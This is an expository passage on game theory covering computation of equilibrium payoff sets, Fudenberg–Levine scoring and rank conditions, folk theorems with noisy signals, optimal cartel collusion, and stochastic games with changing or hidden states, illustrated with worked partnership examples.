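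In practice, a program can still approximate such a set by a shape with a limited number of flat faces. In a three-player game of voluntary contributions with two states, the algorithm took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 38 seconds for the authors' own version of the method of Judd and his co-authors.

They also studied three people who share risks by helping whoever has a low income. If two of them can sign a binding insurance contract with each other, they have less to lose when cooperation with the third breaks down. In the computed example, this effect outweighs the benefit of the contract, and the best attainable combinations of payoffs become worse. Brooks's program is still available, and Kranz's *Package 'RSGSolve'* provides an interface to it for the statistical language R. This version of the package was built in May 2026.

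### Noisy public signals

All these algorithms assume that players observe each other's actions. With noisy signals, each signal has its own promised continuation payoff for each player, so a game with two players and four signals requires choosing eight numbers at once for every action profile. The limit of three corners per profile no longer applies.

Karabegovic wrote a program for this case that handles two players with up to three actions each and up to four signals. It stores the current set W as a list of corners and proceeds as follows.

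1. Convert the list of corners into a list of inequalities that describe the same polygon.
2. For each action profile, add the incentive conditions, which are also linear inequalities in the promises.
3. Find all the payoffs that the profile can produce with promises that satisfy both lists.
4. Combine the results for all profiles and take the smallest convex polygon that contains them.
5. Stop if the area has changed by less than a chosen amount, and otherwise repeat with the new polygon.

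Her main example has the same payoffs as the partnership, but the probability of a good signal is 2/3 if both work, 1/2 if only one does and 1/4 if neither does. At δ = 0.8 or below, the set shrinks to (0, 0), so the partners can only shirk.

At δ = 0.9 a larger set remains, but the number of corners grows so fast that the program needed about 64 hours to reach round 17. Karabegovic then added a routine from computer graphics that simplifies the polygon's outline after each round. The running time fell to about 10 minutes, and the program stopped in round 44, when the area changed by less than the threshold of 0.005.

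The simplification routine deletes corners that lie close to a line between other corners, so the simplified polygon is slightly smaller than the exact one and may exclude some equilibrium payoffs. The result is therefore guaranteed to be an outer bound only when the routine is not used. The program does not compute an inner bound.

At δ = 0.9, one can confirm by hand that the partners can do more than shirk. Since 3p − 2q is only 1, partners who always act alike could never cooperate with these signals, so they have to take turns. The check uses the polygon with corners (0, 0), (0.1, 0.55), (0.3, 0.8), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.55, 0.1).

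| Payoffs to produce | Today | Promise after a good signal | Promise after a bad signal | Resulting payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.8) | First partner works alone | (0.67, 0.43) | (0.22, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.81) |
| (0.1, 0.55) | First partner works alone | (0.44, 0.60) | (0, 0) | (0.10, 0.57) |

In both rows, the first partner would gain 0.1 today by shirking and lose 0.9 × 1/4 × 0.44 = 0.1 later, so working is a best reply. The second partner prefers to shirk. Reversing the roles produces the other two corners. The results reach slightly beyond the original polygon, so the polygon is self-generating. Tossing a fair coin at the start to decide who works first gives each partner an expected payoff of at least 0.55.

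Karabegovic's second example is a duopoly with three outputs per firm and four signals, in which each firm's output affects a separate part of the signal. At δ = 0.9, the computed set covers nearly all feasible and individually rational payoffs. At δ = 1/2 or below, it contains only the one-period equilibrium payoff. Abreu and Sannikov found a six-sided equilibrium payoff set even at δ = 0.3 in a duopoly with almost the same payoffs but observed outputs.

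Exact payoff sets are rarely known for games with noisy signals. Du's *Solving payoff sets of perfect public equilibria* derives them for a game between two firms whose customers learn about product quality from imperfect public information. For each discount factor δ, the set of equilibrium payoffs is either a single point or a symmetric pentagon. The set is constant on each of infinitely many intervals of δ.

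### Accepting approximate equilibria

None of the stopping rules above bounds the number of rounds in advance. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) provides such a bound for stochastic games with observed actions and any number of players. In its model, a coordinator privately recommends an action to each player in every period, and the aim is to find the coordinator's best plan among those the players are willing to follow.

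The algorithm again starts from a set that contains every possible value and applies an operator like B for each state. After each round, it rounds the sets outwards to a grid of evenly spaced points. Every round before the last removes at least one grid point from some state's set, so the process must end. The final sets contain all the true equilibrium values, and each point in them is close to the value of a plan from which no player can gain more than a small, chosen amount by deviating.

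This tolerance avoids the sudden collapse seen in the partnership. At δ = 0.588, a partner who expects the best symmetric payoff of 1.75 would gain only 0.0004 by shirking under the harshest punishment. With a tolerance of 0.001, cooperation would still count as possible.

For a fixed number of players, the running time grows polynomially with the numbers of states and joint actions, but the guaranteed limit can still be very large. With a discount factor of 0.9, tolerances of 0.01 on a total payoff range of 1, and two players besides the coordinator, the limit is about 8 billion rounds per state.

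Letting recommendations depend on history also makes the problem easier to solve. If recommendations may depend only on the current state, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximately optimal plan unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even for two players with four actions each over three periods.

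## Patient players: when deviations can be told apart

In the partnership with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the partners cannot earn more than 3.5 together, because a bad signal does not show which of them should lose future payoff to the other.

Wolitzky shows what changes when each partner has a separate signal. A partner's signal is good with probability p if that partner works and q if not. The signals are independent, and both partners see both. Suppose the partners can pay each other, and whoever has a bad signal owes the other 1/(p − q) = 2.5. Shirking gains 1 but makes this payment 40 percentage points more likely, which costs 1 on average, so working is a best reply. The payments cancel on average, and each partner gets exactly 2. If anyone refuses to pay, both shirk forever. A partner who refuses saves 2.5 now but loses 2 in every later period, so the partners pay whenever δ is at least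 5/9.

Partners without money can use future play in the same way. The one who owes something can work alone in some later periods while the other shirks.

### The highest score in each direction

*Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) gave a general method for finding the payoffs that very patient players can achieve. The method gives each player i a weight λᵢ and finds how large the weighted sum of payoffs λ · v = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_N v_N can be. With two players, the weights (1, 1) give their joint payoff. Weights can also be negative, and maximizing the sum with (−1, 0) means minimizing player 1's payoff.

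It helps to write the promise after signal y as

w(y) = v + [(1 − δ)/δ] x(y).

Here x(y) is the reward or penalty that follows signal y, measured in units of today's payoff. For an action profile α, the score k*(α, λ) is the largest λ · v for which some v and x satisfy three conditions:

vᵢ = uᵢ(α) + Σ π(y | α) xᵢ(y) for every player i,

vᵢ ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, α₋ᵢ) + Σ π(y | aᵢ′, α₋ᵢ) xᵢ(y) for every player i and action aᵢ′,

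λ · x(y) ≤ 0 for every signal y.

The first two lines are the familiar promise-keeping and incentive conditions, which no longer depend on δ. Under the last line, rewards and penalties can transfer or destroy weighted payoff but cannot create it, because if v has the highest weighted sum of any equilibrium payoff, no continuation payoff can have a higher one.

All the conditions are linear in v and x, so this is a linear program. A score cannot exceed λ · u(α), the weighted payoff from the actions themselves. It equals this bound if the players can enforce α by transfers alone, and economists then call α orthogonally enforceable in direction λ.

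Let k*(λ) be the highest score of any profile, including profiles in which players randomise. Each direction then gives a half-space, the set of all v with λ · v ≤ k*(λ). Let M be the intersection of these half-spaces over all directions. The theorem has two parts:

- E(δ) lies inside M at every discount factor.
- If M has as many dimensions as there are players, E(δ) converges to M as δ approaches 1.

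The first part follows from self-generation. Suppose E(δ) extended beyond M in some direction λ, and take the equilibrium payoff furthest in that direction. Its continuation payoffs lie no further in that direction, so they satisfy the last condition of the program. The payoff's weighted sum is therefore at most k*(λ), which contradicts the assumption.

For two players, the dimension condition requires M to have positive area. If their interests coincided perfectly, M would be at most a line segment, and one player could never gain at the other's expense. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi, 2007) extended the method to cases where the condition fails.

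### Scores in the partnership

Return to the partnership with a single signal and take λ = (1, 1). If both partners are to work, each must lose 1/(p − q) after a bad signal, as in the best symmetric equilibrium, and transfers cannot reduce the total loss. The score is therefore

4 − 2(1 − p)/(p − q).

If partner 1 works alone, the total today is only 2, but the partners need not destroy any payoff. A bad signal is evidence against partner 1 only, because partner 2 is supposed to shirk, and if partner 2 worked instead, a good signal would be more likely. The partners can therefore transfer payoff from partner 1 to partner 2 after a bad signal and in the other direction after a good one. The table compares the earlier example (r = 0.3) with Karabegovic's noisier one.

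| Actions today | Joint payoff today | Score with p, q, r = 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | Score with p, q, r = 2/3, 1/2, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| One works, the other shirks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both shirk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomising does not raise the highest score in either example. In the first, joint effort is best despite the false alarms. The limit of 3.5 therefore also applies to PPE in mixed strategies.

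With the noisier signals, false alarms cancel the entire gain from joint effort. Very patient partners who take turns can still get almost 1 each, compared with at least 0.55 in the equilibrium found earlier for δ = 0.9.

Other directions limit how unequal the payoffs can be. In the noisier partnership, take λ = (1, −6), which means maximizing v₁ − 6v₂. If partner 2 works alone, the weighted payoff today is 3 + 6 = 9. To make partner 2 work, x₂ must be at least 4 higher after a good signal than after a bad one, which lowers the weighted sum of rewards by at least 24. Partner 1's reward can rise by at most 6, because a larger rise would make partner 1 work too. The weighted sum is therefore at least 18 lower after a good signal than after a bad one. Good signals come half the time, so the score is 9 − 9 = 0. No other profile does better, so v₁ cannot exceed 6v₂.

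This limit, the same limit for the other partner, and the limit of 2 on the total make M a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (12/7, 2/7) and (2/7, 12/7). The feasible and individually rational region is much larger and extends to (2, 2), but even extremely patient partners cannot reach most of it with this signal.

The straight edges are typical of pure strategies. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille proved in *On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set in repeated and stochastic games* that the limit set for pure-strategy PPE always has finitely many corners and flat faces. This is not always true with mixed strategies, even for two players.

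Fudenberg and Levine also used a simple partnership to show how to find the limit set when the folk theorem fails. In their other example, two competing capitalists who cannot fully observe each other's conduct may both end up worse off if their firms merge and they split the profits. Their method also covers long-lived players who face a series of short-lived ones, such as a shop with passing customers. Short-lived players care only about today, so the program includes only profiles in which they play a best reply to today's actions.

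### Two conditions on the signals

Fudenberg and colleagues asked when M equals the entire feasible and individually rational region. Their conditions concern the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

When the others follow α, each action of player i gives a vector of signal probabilities. The profile α has individual full rank for player i if these vectors are linearly independent. Different actions, or mixtures of actions, then produce different signal probabilities. Rewards that depend on the signal can therefore make the player exactly indifferent between all actions, so the players can enforce α if large enough rewards are available.

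Pairwise full rank is a condition on the matrix formed by stacking player i's rows above player j's. The row for "nobody deviates" is in both blocks, so the rank can be at most the number of i's actions plus the number of j's actions, minus 1. The profile has pairwise full rank if the rank reaches this maximum. The signals then separate deviations by i from deviations by j.

In the partnership, each player has two actions, so pairwise full rank requires a rank of 3. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the single signal gives these rows when both are supposed to work:

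| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Partner 1 shirks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partner 2 shirks | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rows for the two deviations are identical. Even if they differed, a matrix with only two columns could not have rank 3. Separate signals for the partners give four possible outcomes:

| | Both good | Only 1's good | Only 2's good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
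| Partner 1 shirks | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Partner 2 shirks | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These rows are linearly independent, so the condition holds. Three outcomes could be enough for two players with two actions each, but two firms that each choose among 15 outputs would need at least 29 outcomes.

Pairwise full rank is sufficient but not necessary for transfers to work. When one partner works alone, the signal has only two values, but transfers work because the two deviations move the probability of each value in opposite directions.

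### The folk theorem with noisy signals

Levin's statement of the theorem assumes that the feasible set has as many dimensions as there are players, that every player's actions have linearly independent signal probabilities whatever the others do, and that for every pair of players some profile has pairwise full rank. Under these assumptions, for any closed set of payoffs strictly inside the feasible and individually rational region, there is a discount factor above which every payoff in the set is a PPE payoff.

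One profile with pairwise full rank for each pair of players is enough, because players can mix a little of it into whatever else they play. The resulting profile has pairwise full rank and can be arbitrarily close to the one they want. A blog summary, *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), notes that almost all games have such a profile if there are enough public outcomes.

The proof shows that no direction cuts off any of the region. If at least two players have non-zero weights, pairwise full rank allows transfers that provide incentives, and the score equals the weighted payoff from the actions. Pairs are enough even in a larger group, because if transfers between players 1 and 2 and between players 2 and 3 can provide incentives, so can transfers among all three. The number of signals therefore does not have to grow with the number of players.

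Directions in which only one player has weight need a different argument, because no other player's payoff can offset that player's. To find the highest payoff for player 1, we use the profile that player 1 likes best. Player 1 is then already making a best reply and needs no incentive. The other players have no weight, so they can receive whatever rewards they need.

To hold player 1 to the minmax payoff, the other players must be willing to carry out the punishment, which requires individual full rank for each of them at the punishing profile. Without it, the players can still threaten to return to an equilibrium of the stage game, and the theorem then covers all payoffs strictly inside the region that give every player more than that equilibrium does.

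Weaker conditions are enough in some settings. Wolitzky notes that the version of the folk theorem with stage-game threats needs no rank condition if each player has a separate, independent signal and a realised payoff that depends only on the player's own action and the public signal. Cavounidis and colleagues have a folk theorem for strategies that remain equilibria at every sufficiently high discount factor. They extend it to noisy public signals that are independent across players in this way, assuming individual full rank and public randomisation.

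### Why small transfers fit inside a smooth set

In the program for k*(λ), the edge of the payoff set is a straight line along which players can transfer any amount. The actual set is bounded and usually curves away from that line. The second part of Fudenberg and Levine's theorem holds because patient players need only small transfers, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

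In the partnership with separate signals and no money, let W be the disc of radius 0.5 centred on (1.4, 1.4), which lies inside the feasible and individually rational region. To show that W is self-generating, we must show that the partners can produce every payoff on its edge with promises from W. The point on the edge closest to (2, 2) is about (1.754, 1.754).

To produce the target payoff, both partners work today. They earn 2 today, slightly more than the target, so the average promise can be slightly less than the target, which puts it just inside the disc. After a bad signal about only one partner, they shift the promise parallel to the edge, by 2.5(1 − δ)/δ for each partner. The shifted promise must stay in the disc.

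| δ | Distance of the average promise from the edge | Length of the shift | Room for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.393 | 0.193 |
| 0.99 | 0.0035 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| 0.999 | 0.00035 | 0.0035 | 0.019 |

The shift is too long at δ = 0.9 but fits easily at 0.99. For this point, the lowest discount factor that works is about 0.973. When 1 − δ falls by a factor of 10, the shift shrinks by the same factor, but the room for it shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2 (√10).

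By Pythagoras's theorem, a point at a small distance h inside the edge of a circle of radius R can move about √(2Rh) sideways before leaving the circle. Since h is proportional to 1 − δ, this room is of order √(1 − δ). The necessary shifts are of order 1 − δ, so they fit once δ is close enough to 1.

The same reasoning applies to every point on the edge of any smooth convex set strictly inside M, although the players may need different actions for different points. Because the edge is compact, a single discount factor works for all of it. For points in the interior, the players can play an equilibrium of the stage game today and promise a slightly adjusted payoff that doesn't depend on the signal.

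This argument fails at a sharp corner such as (2, 2), where any sideways movement, however short, takes the promise outside the set by a distance proportional to the movement. The players can still approach the corner with smaller and smaller discs, but halving both the radius and the distance from the corner requires 1 − δ to be about four times smaller.

### A cartel that pays in market share

*Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell 1999, published 2001) applies the idea of transfers to a cartel whose members can see one another's prices but not one another's costs. Each firm's cost changes at random every period. The cartel earns most if the firm with the lowest cost serves the market, but a high-cost firm then has a reason to pretend its cost is low.

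Suppose two firms sell at a price of 10 and each has a cost of 2 or 6 with equal probability, independently of the past. Total sales are 1 per period. The firms announce their costs, and the one with the lower cost serves the whole market. If their costs are the same, they split the market equally. If both are honest, their combined profit averages 7 per period, compared with 6 if they always split the market equally.

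A high-cost firm that claims a low cost gains half the market, whatever its rival announces, and so earns 2 more today. To deter this, a firm that announces a low cost and serves the market alone can owe its rival future profits with a present value of 2. A firm then owes 2 half the time if it announces a low cost and is owed 2 half the time if it announces a high cost, so lying lowers its expected future profits by 2, which cancels the gain. A low-cost firm still prefers to tell the truth, because lying would lose it 4 today.

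The cartel can repay such debts with market share. Athey and Bagwell's later paper, *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2004), describes a scheme in which the low-cost firm gets the larger share in odd periods and gives up part of the market in even periods. In the example, a unit of sales in an even period earns 6 on average. At δ = 0.9, the debtor must give up about 37 percent of the market, which cuts its share from 50 to 13 percent. Together, the firms then earn about 6.5 per period.

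The firms lose some profit because the one that serves most of the market in an even period may have the higher cost. The best scheme avoids this loss by shifting market share only when the firms have the same cost, so total profit doesn't depend on who makes the sale. Athey and Bagwell prove that if there are finitely many possible costs, the cartel can earn the first-best profit at discount factors below 1. The firms must be patient enough to wait for periods in which their costs are equal, and to resist undercutting the agreed price.

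Punishments that fall on both firms do much worse. In the example, the equal punishment that ensures honesty with the least lost profit takes 4 from each firm whenever both announce low costs. This happens a quarter of the time and reduces the joint profit from 7 to 5, which is less than the firms earn by ignoring their costs and splitting the market. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) studies cartels in which all firms bear punishments equally. Athey and Bagwell report that the best such cartel can keep a rigid price and share the market equally, provided the distribution of costs satisfies a regularity condition.

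Compensating a rival with future market share works less well when costs persist. A firm that had a low cost last period probably still has one, so if it gives up market share now to compensate its rival, sales tend to move to a less efficient firm. With two possible costs, Athey and Bagwell (2004) find that first-best collusion remains possible only if the firms are patient relative to how long costs last. If costs never change, patient firms again do best with a rigid price and equal shares, under the same regularity condition.

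### How much patience is enough

The folk theorem depends on the rank of the signal matrix, not on how noisy the signals are. In the partnership with separate signals, suppose shirking raises the chance of a bad signal only from 10 to 11 percent. The rank is still 3, so the limit set is the same. But each partner must now lose 100 instead of 2.5 after a bad signal, in units of today's payoff. For the point on the disc considered above, the necessary discount factor rises from 0.973 to about 0.99998.

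The theorem also does not give the rate at which equilibrium payoffs approach the limit. *How Fast Do Equilibrium Payoff Sets Converge in Repeated Games?* (Hörner and Takahashi, 2016) studies this rate under conditions that guarantee the folk theorem. With noisy public signals, the distance between the equilibrium set and its limit shrinks at least as fast as (1 − δ)^(1/4), and in some games no faster. Under mild conditions, payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minmax can be approached at the faster rate (1 − δ)^(1/2), as with the shrinking discs.

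These rates are slow at the discount factors economists use. If 1 − δ is 2 percent, its square root is about 14 percent and its fourth root about 38 percent. The actual loss is one of these numbers times a constant that depends on the game. Hörner and Takahashi give no general formula for this constant. With perfect monitoring, sufficiently patient players can reach every payoff above the minmax exactly, including efficient ones.

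A mediator who hides the signals from the players could watch for many periods, count the good signals and punish only if there were too few. Pooling the evidence makes the test more accurate, which could speed up convergence, but it also requires larger punishments, which are harder to deliver as transfers. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024), in *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, found that the two effects nearly cancel. Near a corner of the feasible set, the loss still shrinks roughly like (1 − δ)^(1/2), and secrecy improves on this by at most a logarithmic factor. If the edge of the feasible set is smoothly curved, as it can be when players choose from a continuum of actions, the loss can shrink like 1 − δ even if everyone sees every signal.

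The folk theorem also doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will choose. In the partnership with separate signals, very patient partners can get almost 2 each, but they can also shirk forever or share the payoff very unequally. So knowing that the partners are patient and well informed rules out almost no payoff above the minmax.

For players with a given, moderate discount factor, the limit set M is only an outer bound, and the true set may be far smaller. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) bound the strength of incentives in terms of patience and signal precision jointly. Some games allow exact results for impatient players. In *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013) study players who interfere with one another when they use a shared resource. They show that if this interference is strong enough to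 rule out efficient sharing in the short run, efficient sharing over time becomes easier to sustain, even among impatient players with limited information.

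## Patient players in a changing environment

In a repeated game, the same set of future payoffs is available whatever happens today. In a stochastic game, a single deviation may shrink that set permanently by moving the game to an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-period game can be the first period of such a stochastic game. Suppose the partners choose once whether to work, then enter an absorbing state where their actions no longer affect their payoffs. Nothing that happens later can reward or punish their choice, so they shirk however patient they are.

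Absorbing states can also prevent the set of equilibrium payoffs from converging as δ approaches 1. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018) gives an example in which two players observe everything. Player 1 can take a payoff of 1/2 forever, which leaves player 2 with 0, or let player 2 decide. Player 2 can then take 1/2 forever, which leaves player 1 with 0, or agree to a joint project. The project yields payoffs of (1, 0) each period until both players switch it permanently to (0, 1). If only one of them tries to switch, both get −1 forever.

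Each player agrees to the project only for a payoff of at least 1/2, and together they can never get more than 1, so each must get exactly 1/2. The N periods before the switch must therefore have half the total weight, which means δ^N = 1/2. A whole number N satisfies this at some discount factors, such as δ ≈ 0.933 (N = 10) and δ ≈ 0.9931 (N = 100), and player 2 can then get anything from 0 to 1/2. At most discount factors no whole number fits, and the only equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0). Both cases occur arbitrarily close to δ = 1, so the equilibrium set has no limit as δ approaches 1. The example depends on the players having no public draw during the game, because such a draw would let them randomise the date of the switch.

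### When the starting state stops mattering

Dutta (1995) showed in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* that patient players can do as well in many stochastic games as in repeated ones if they observe one another's actions. Irreducibility is a simple condition under which his argument holds. A game is irreducible despite player i if, for any two states, some path leads from the first to the second and the other players can give each of its steps positive probability, whatever player i does. The game is irreducible if this holds for every player.

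A game is irreducible if demand changes regardless of what firms do and can return to any level. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also mention a model in which firms gain know-how by selling and lose it by forgetting. A game with an absorbing state is not irreducible unless it has no other states.

Irreducibility limits how much a bad starting state can lower payoffs. If player i's opponents choose all their actions with equal probability, the game has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching any given state within as many periods as there are states. Suppose this gives players in a bad state a 10 percent chance per period of reaching a good one. The wait takes up 53 percent of discounted time at δ = 0.9, but only 9 percent at 0.99 and 1 percent at 0.999. Very patient players can therefore get almost the same payoffs from either state.

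The minmax payoff also stops depending on the starting state, because player i cannot keep the game away from the states where the others can punish most effectively. This is why the condition has to hold whatever player i does.

The feasible payoffs depend on how the states follow one another. In an example by Fudenberg and Yamamoto, one action pays 1 today and leads to a state that pays 0, while another pays 0 today and leads to a state that pays 3. Both states lead back to the original one. The second action is better whenever δ exceeds 1/3. Players therefore cannot treat each state as a separate repeated game unless their actions have no effect on future states.

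### Following play until the state returns

With noisy signals, the one-period operator needs a separate set of promises for each state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto avoid this by following play until the state returns to its present value. Let the current state be ω, and let τ be the number of periods until it is ω again. A public strategy profile and promises w from a set W produce the payoff vector v if

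v = E[(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + … + δ^(τ−1) u_τ) + δ^τ w(h)],

and no player can gain by deviating at any time before the return. Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs in each period, and the promise w(h) can depend on all the states and signals seen until the return. If the state never returns, the last term is zero.

A set W is return-generating if players can produce every payoff in it this way. If B^ω now stands for this longer operator, the two central theorems become:

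- E^ω(δ) = B^ω(δ, E^ω(δ)).
- Every bounded return-generating set for ω lies inside E^ω(δ).

Both hold at every discount factor and do not require irreducibility. The promised payoffs take effect only when the state returns to ω, so they come from the same set as the payoff they support.

In the game of booms and slumps with δ = 0.9, each partner can get 3.675 starting from a boom. They work until the next boom and look only at the last signal before it. If that signal was good, they start again with 3.675. If it was bad, they reduce the promised payoff by 1.67 if the signal came in a boom and by 0.56 if it came in a slump. A partner who shirks in a slump gains 0.1 in discounted terms. The next period is a boom with probability one-half, and shirking makes a bad signal 40 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.1.

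Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove the folk theorem using strategies in which actions depend only on the current state until the game returns to state ω. For each state, they choose a path back to ω and reward good signals only if the game follows that path. The signals on the path must therefore be informative about actions.

Their rank conditions apply the earlier ones to individual steps. For a step from ω to ω′, the matrix contains the probabilities π^ω(y, ω′ | a), with one column for each signal y and the next state held fixed. Any two states must have a path between them on which every pure action profile has individual full rank at each step. The two states must also have a path on which, at each step, every pair of players has some profile with pairwise full rank. Transitions outside these paths can be uninformative.

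If these conditions hold and the limiting set of feasible and individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, the set of PPE payoffs converges to that whole set from every starting state. Almost all irreducible games satisfy the rank conditions if there are enough signals, and the minimum number is the same as in a repeated game.

### Looking a fixed number of periods ahead

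Hörner and colleagues divide the game into blocks of T periods and adjust promises at the end of each block, whatever the state is then. This gives a linear program for the limit payoffs, like the one for repeated games. For weights λ, the program makes λ · v as large as possible by choosing an action profile α^ω for each state and increments x(ω, y, ω′) for each signal and next state. It must satisfy

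v = u^ω(α^ω) + Σ π^ω(y, ω′ | α^ω) x(ω, y, ω′) in every state ω,

and no player may gain by deviating in any state. The weighted increments λ · x must also add up to at most zero around every cycle of states, whatever signals occur along the way.

In a repeated game, each weighted increment has to be at most zero by itself. With changing states this would be too strict, because an increment also includes the effect of moving to a better or worse state. In the boom-and-slump game, moving from a slump to a boom is worth 3.5 to each partner, in units of one period's payoff, and the move back costs 3.5. These amounts cancel over a full cycle. After a bad signal, each partner also loses 7.5 in a boom or 2.5 in a slump. The payoff is then the same in both states:

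- In a boom: 6 − 0.1 × 7.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.5.
- In a slump: 2 − 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.5.

Blocks make it possible to use the condition on cycles. Any long sequence of states consists of complete cycles plus at most as many leftover steps as there are states. The increments over the complete cycles cannot push the promise outwards. If the target payoff is strictly inside the limit set, every period leaves some slack, and in a long enough block the total slack outweighs the effect of the leftover steps. The promise at the end of the block then stays in the set.

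As before, each direction gives a half-space, and H is their intersection. If H has as many dimensions as there are players, the payoffs available from every starting state converge to H. If the limit of the equilibrium set doesn't depend on the starting state, this limit is H, even when the folk theorem fails. When actions don't affect the states, H depends only on how often each state occurs in the long run. The persistence of booms, which lowered the patience needed for cooperation, therefore doesn't affect the limit set.

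Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that, at a fixed discount factor, looking T periods ahead need not describe the equilibrium set. A block that starts in a boom may end in a slump, when the partners can promise each other less, so no single set of promises is right at the end of every block. Return generation avoids this problem because each block starts and ends in the same state. As δ approaches 1, the best symmetric payoffs in the two states both converge to 3.5.

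### The next state as a signal

Hörner and colleagues impose their rank conditions on the joint distribution of the signal and the next state. These conditions are weaker than requiring the signal to be informative after a given transition, because the transition can itself reveal what a player did.

In one example, the players observe no signal other than the state. Player 1 acts only in state 1 and player 2 only in state 2. The player who acts can keep, which gives both players 1, or help, which gives the other player 3 and the helper 0. The state stays the same with probability 0.9 after helping and 0.1 after keeping. If both always help, each gets 3/2 on average.

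Keeping instead of helping gives a player 1 more today and makes the state 80 percentage points less likely to stay the same. To make helping worthwhile, the player's continuation payoff, in units of today's payoff, must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 higher if the state stays the same than if it changes. The other player's payoff can fall by the same amount, so their total payoff doesn't fall. Very patient players can therefore get almost 3/2 each. If helping and keeping led to the same transition probabilities, nobody would help, and both would get 1.

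The information is sometimes too poor for a folk theorem, as in another game Hörner and colleagues study, where two political parties face households who care only about the present. The party in power either collects a tax τ or secretly confiscates all output, which is worth 1. It stays in power with probability p_H if it collects only the tax and with a lower probability p_L if it confiscates. Households produce only if they think confiscation is unlikely enough.

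Suppose the tax is 0.3, p_H is 0.9 and p_L is 0.5. Confiscating gains 0.7 and makes losing power 40 percentage points more likely, so losing power must cost the party 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. A party that keeps to the tax still loses power one time in ten, so its payoff can't exceed 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.125, however patient it is. If p_L were above 2/3, this limit would be negative, and in equilibrium the households would produce nothing.

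### When periods become short

Players put more weight on the next period if they are more patient or if periods are shorter. In a repeated game, both changes raise δ in the same way. Hörner and colleagues warn that in a stochastic game, shorter periods should also make a change of state less likely in each period. For example, a recession that has a 10 percent chance of ending each month has only about a 0.35 percent chance of ending each day.

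Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, let periods shrink while players' impatience and the rate at which states change stay fixed per unit of time. The starting state still matters in the limit, because players spend a significant share of discounted time in it. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* explains that this share shrinks to zero when periods instead have a fixed length and players become more patient.

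In an example by Pęski and Wiseman, only one of two players can help the other at any time. In state i, player i can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 2, and the state changes occasionally, regardless of what the players do. If the transition probabilities per period were fixed, very patient players would spend half their discounted time in each state, so always helping would give each of them a payoff of 1/2.

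Now let the probability of a change in each period be 1 − δ. A player who can help today then spends slightly more than two thirds of discounted time in that state. Always helping is worth slightly less than

(2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0,

so the player would rather never help. In the only PPE, nobody ever does, even if the players can make their moves at extremely short intervals and observe each other perfectly. If the benefit is even slightly more than 2, cooperation becomes possible with short enough periods and informative signals.

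A folk theorem for this setting cannot include every feasible payoff above today's minmax, because such a payoff may require a player to accept less than the minmax in some later state. No equilibrium can deliver a payoff of that kind. Pęski and Wiseman therefore look for a family of payoff sets, one for each state, with two properties. First, players can produce every payoff in the family using actions today and, after a change of state, payoffs from the family. Second, each payoff is at least as high as the worst punishment available when players may use only the family's payoffs after a change of state.

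The largest such family contains all limiting PPE payoffs. If its sets have full dimension and the usual rank conditions hold in each state, it equals the limit in almost all games with finitely many states. The game of taking turns to help is an exception when the benefit is exactly 2. The theorem allows absorbing states, so it also covers races in which the first firm to make a breakthrough captures the market forever.

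### When players cannot see the state

Firms often have to set prices before they know how strong demand is. If they observe one another's actions and the same public signals, they always share the same belief about demand, which is the hidden state. One can then treat this belief as an observed state. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and from any starting belief the firms can reach only finitely many in a given time, so irreducibility can never hold for beliefs.

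In *Stochastic games with hidden states*, Yamamoto (2019) shows that a folk theorem can still hold because patient players' payoffs may not depend on their initial belief. Suppose booms and slumps each have a three-quarters chance of continuing, and firms receive no signals. Then the difference between any two initial beliefs halves each period and is about a thousandth of its original size after ten periods. Signals complicate the argument, but Yamamoto proves that the initial belief stops mattering if every signal and every next state always has a positive probability.

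That condition excludes some natural cases. For example, fishermen who cannot count the fish in a gulf know that the stock can't be at its highest level after heavy fishing. Yamamoto's weaker conditions concern only which states the players think possible. The condition for feasible payoffs is that the players, acting together, can move from any such set of states to any other that can persist. The condition for punishments is similar, but must hold even when one player resists. The folk theorem follows from these conditions if actions are observed, public randomisation is available and the payoff set has full dimension.

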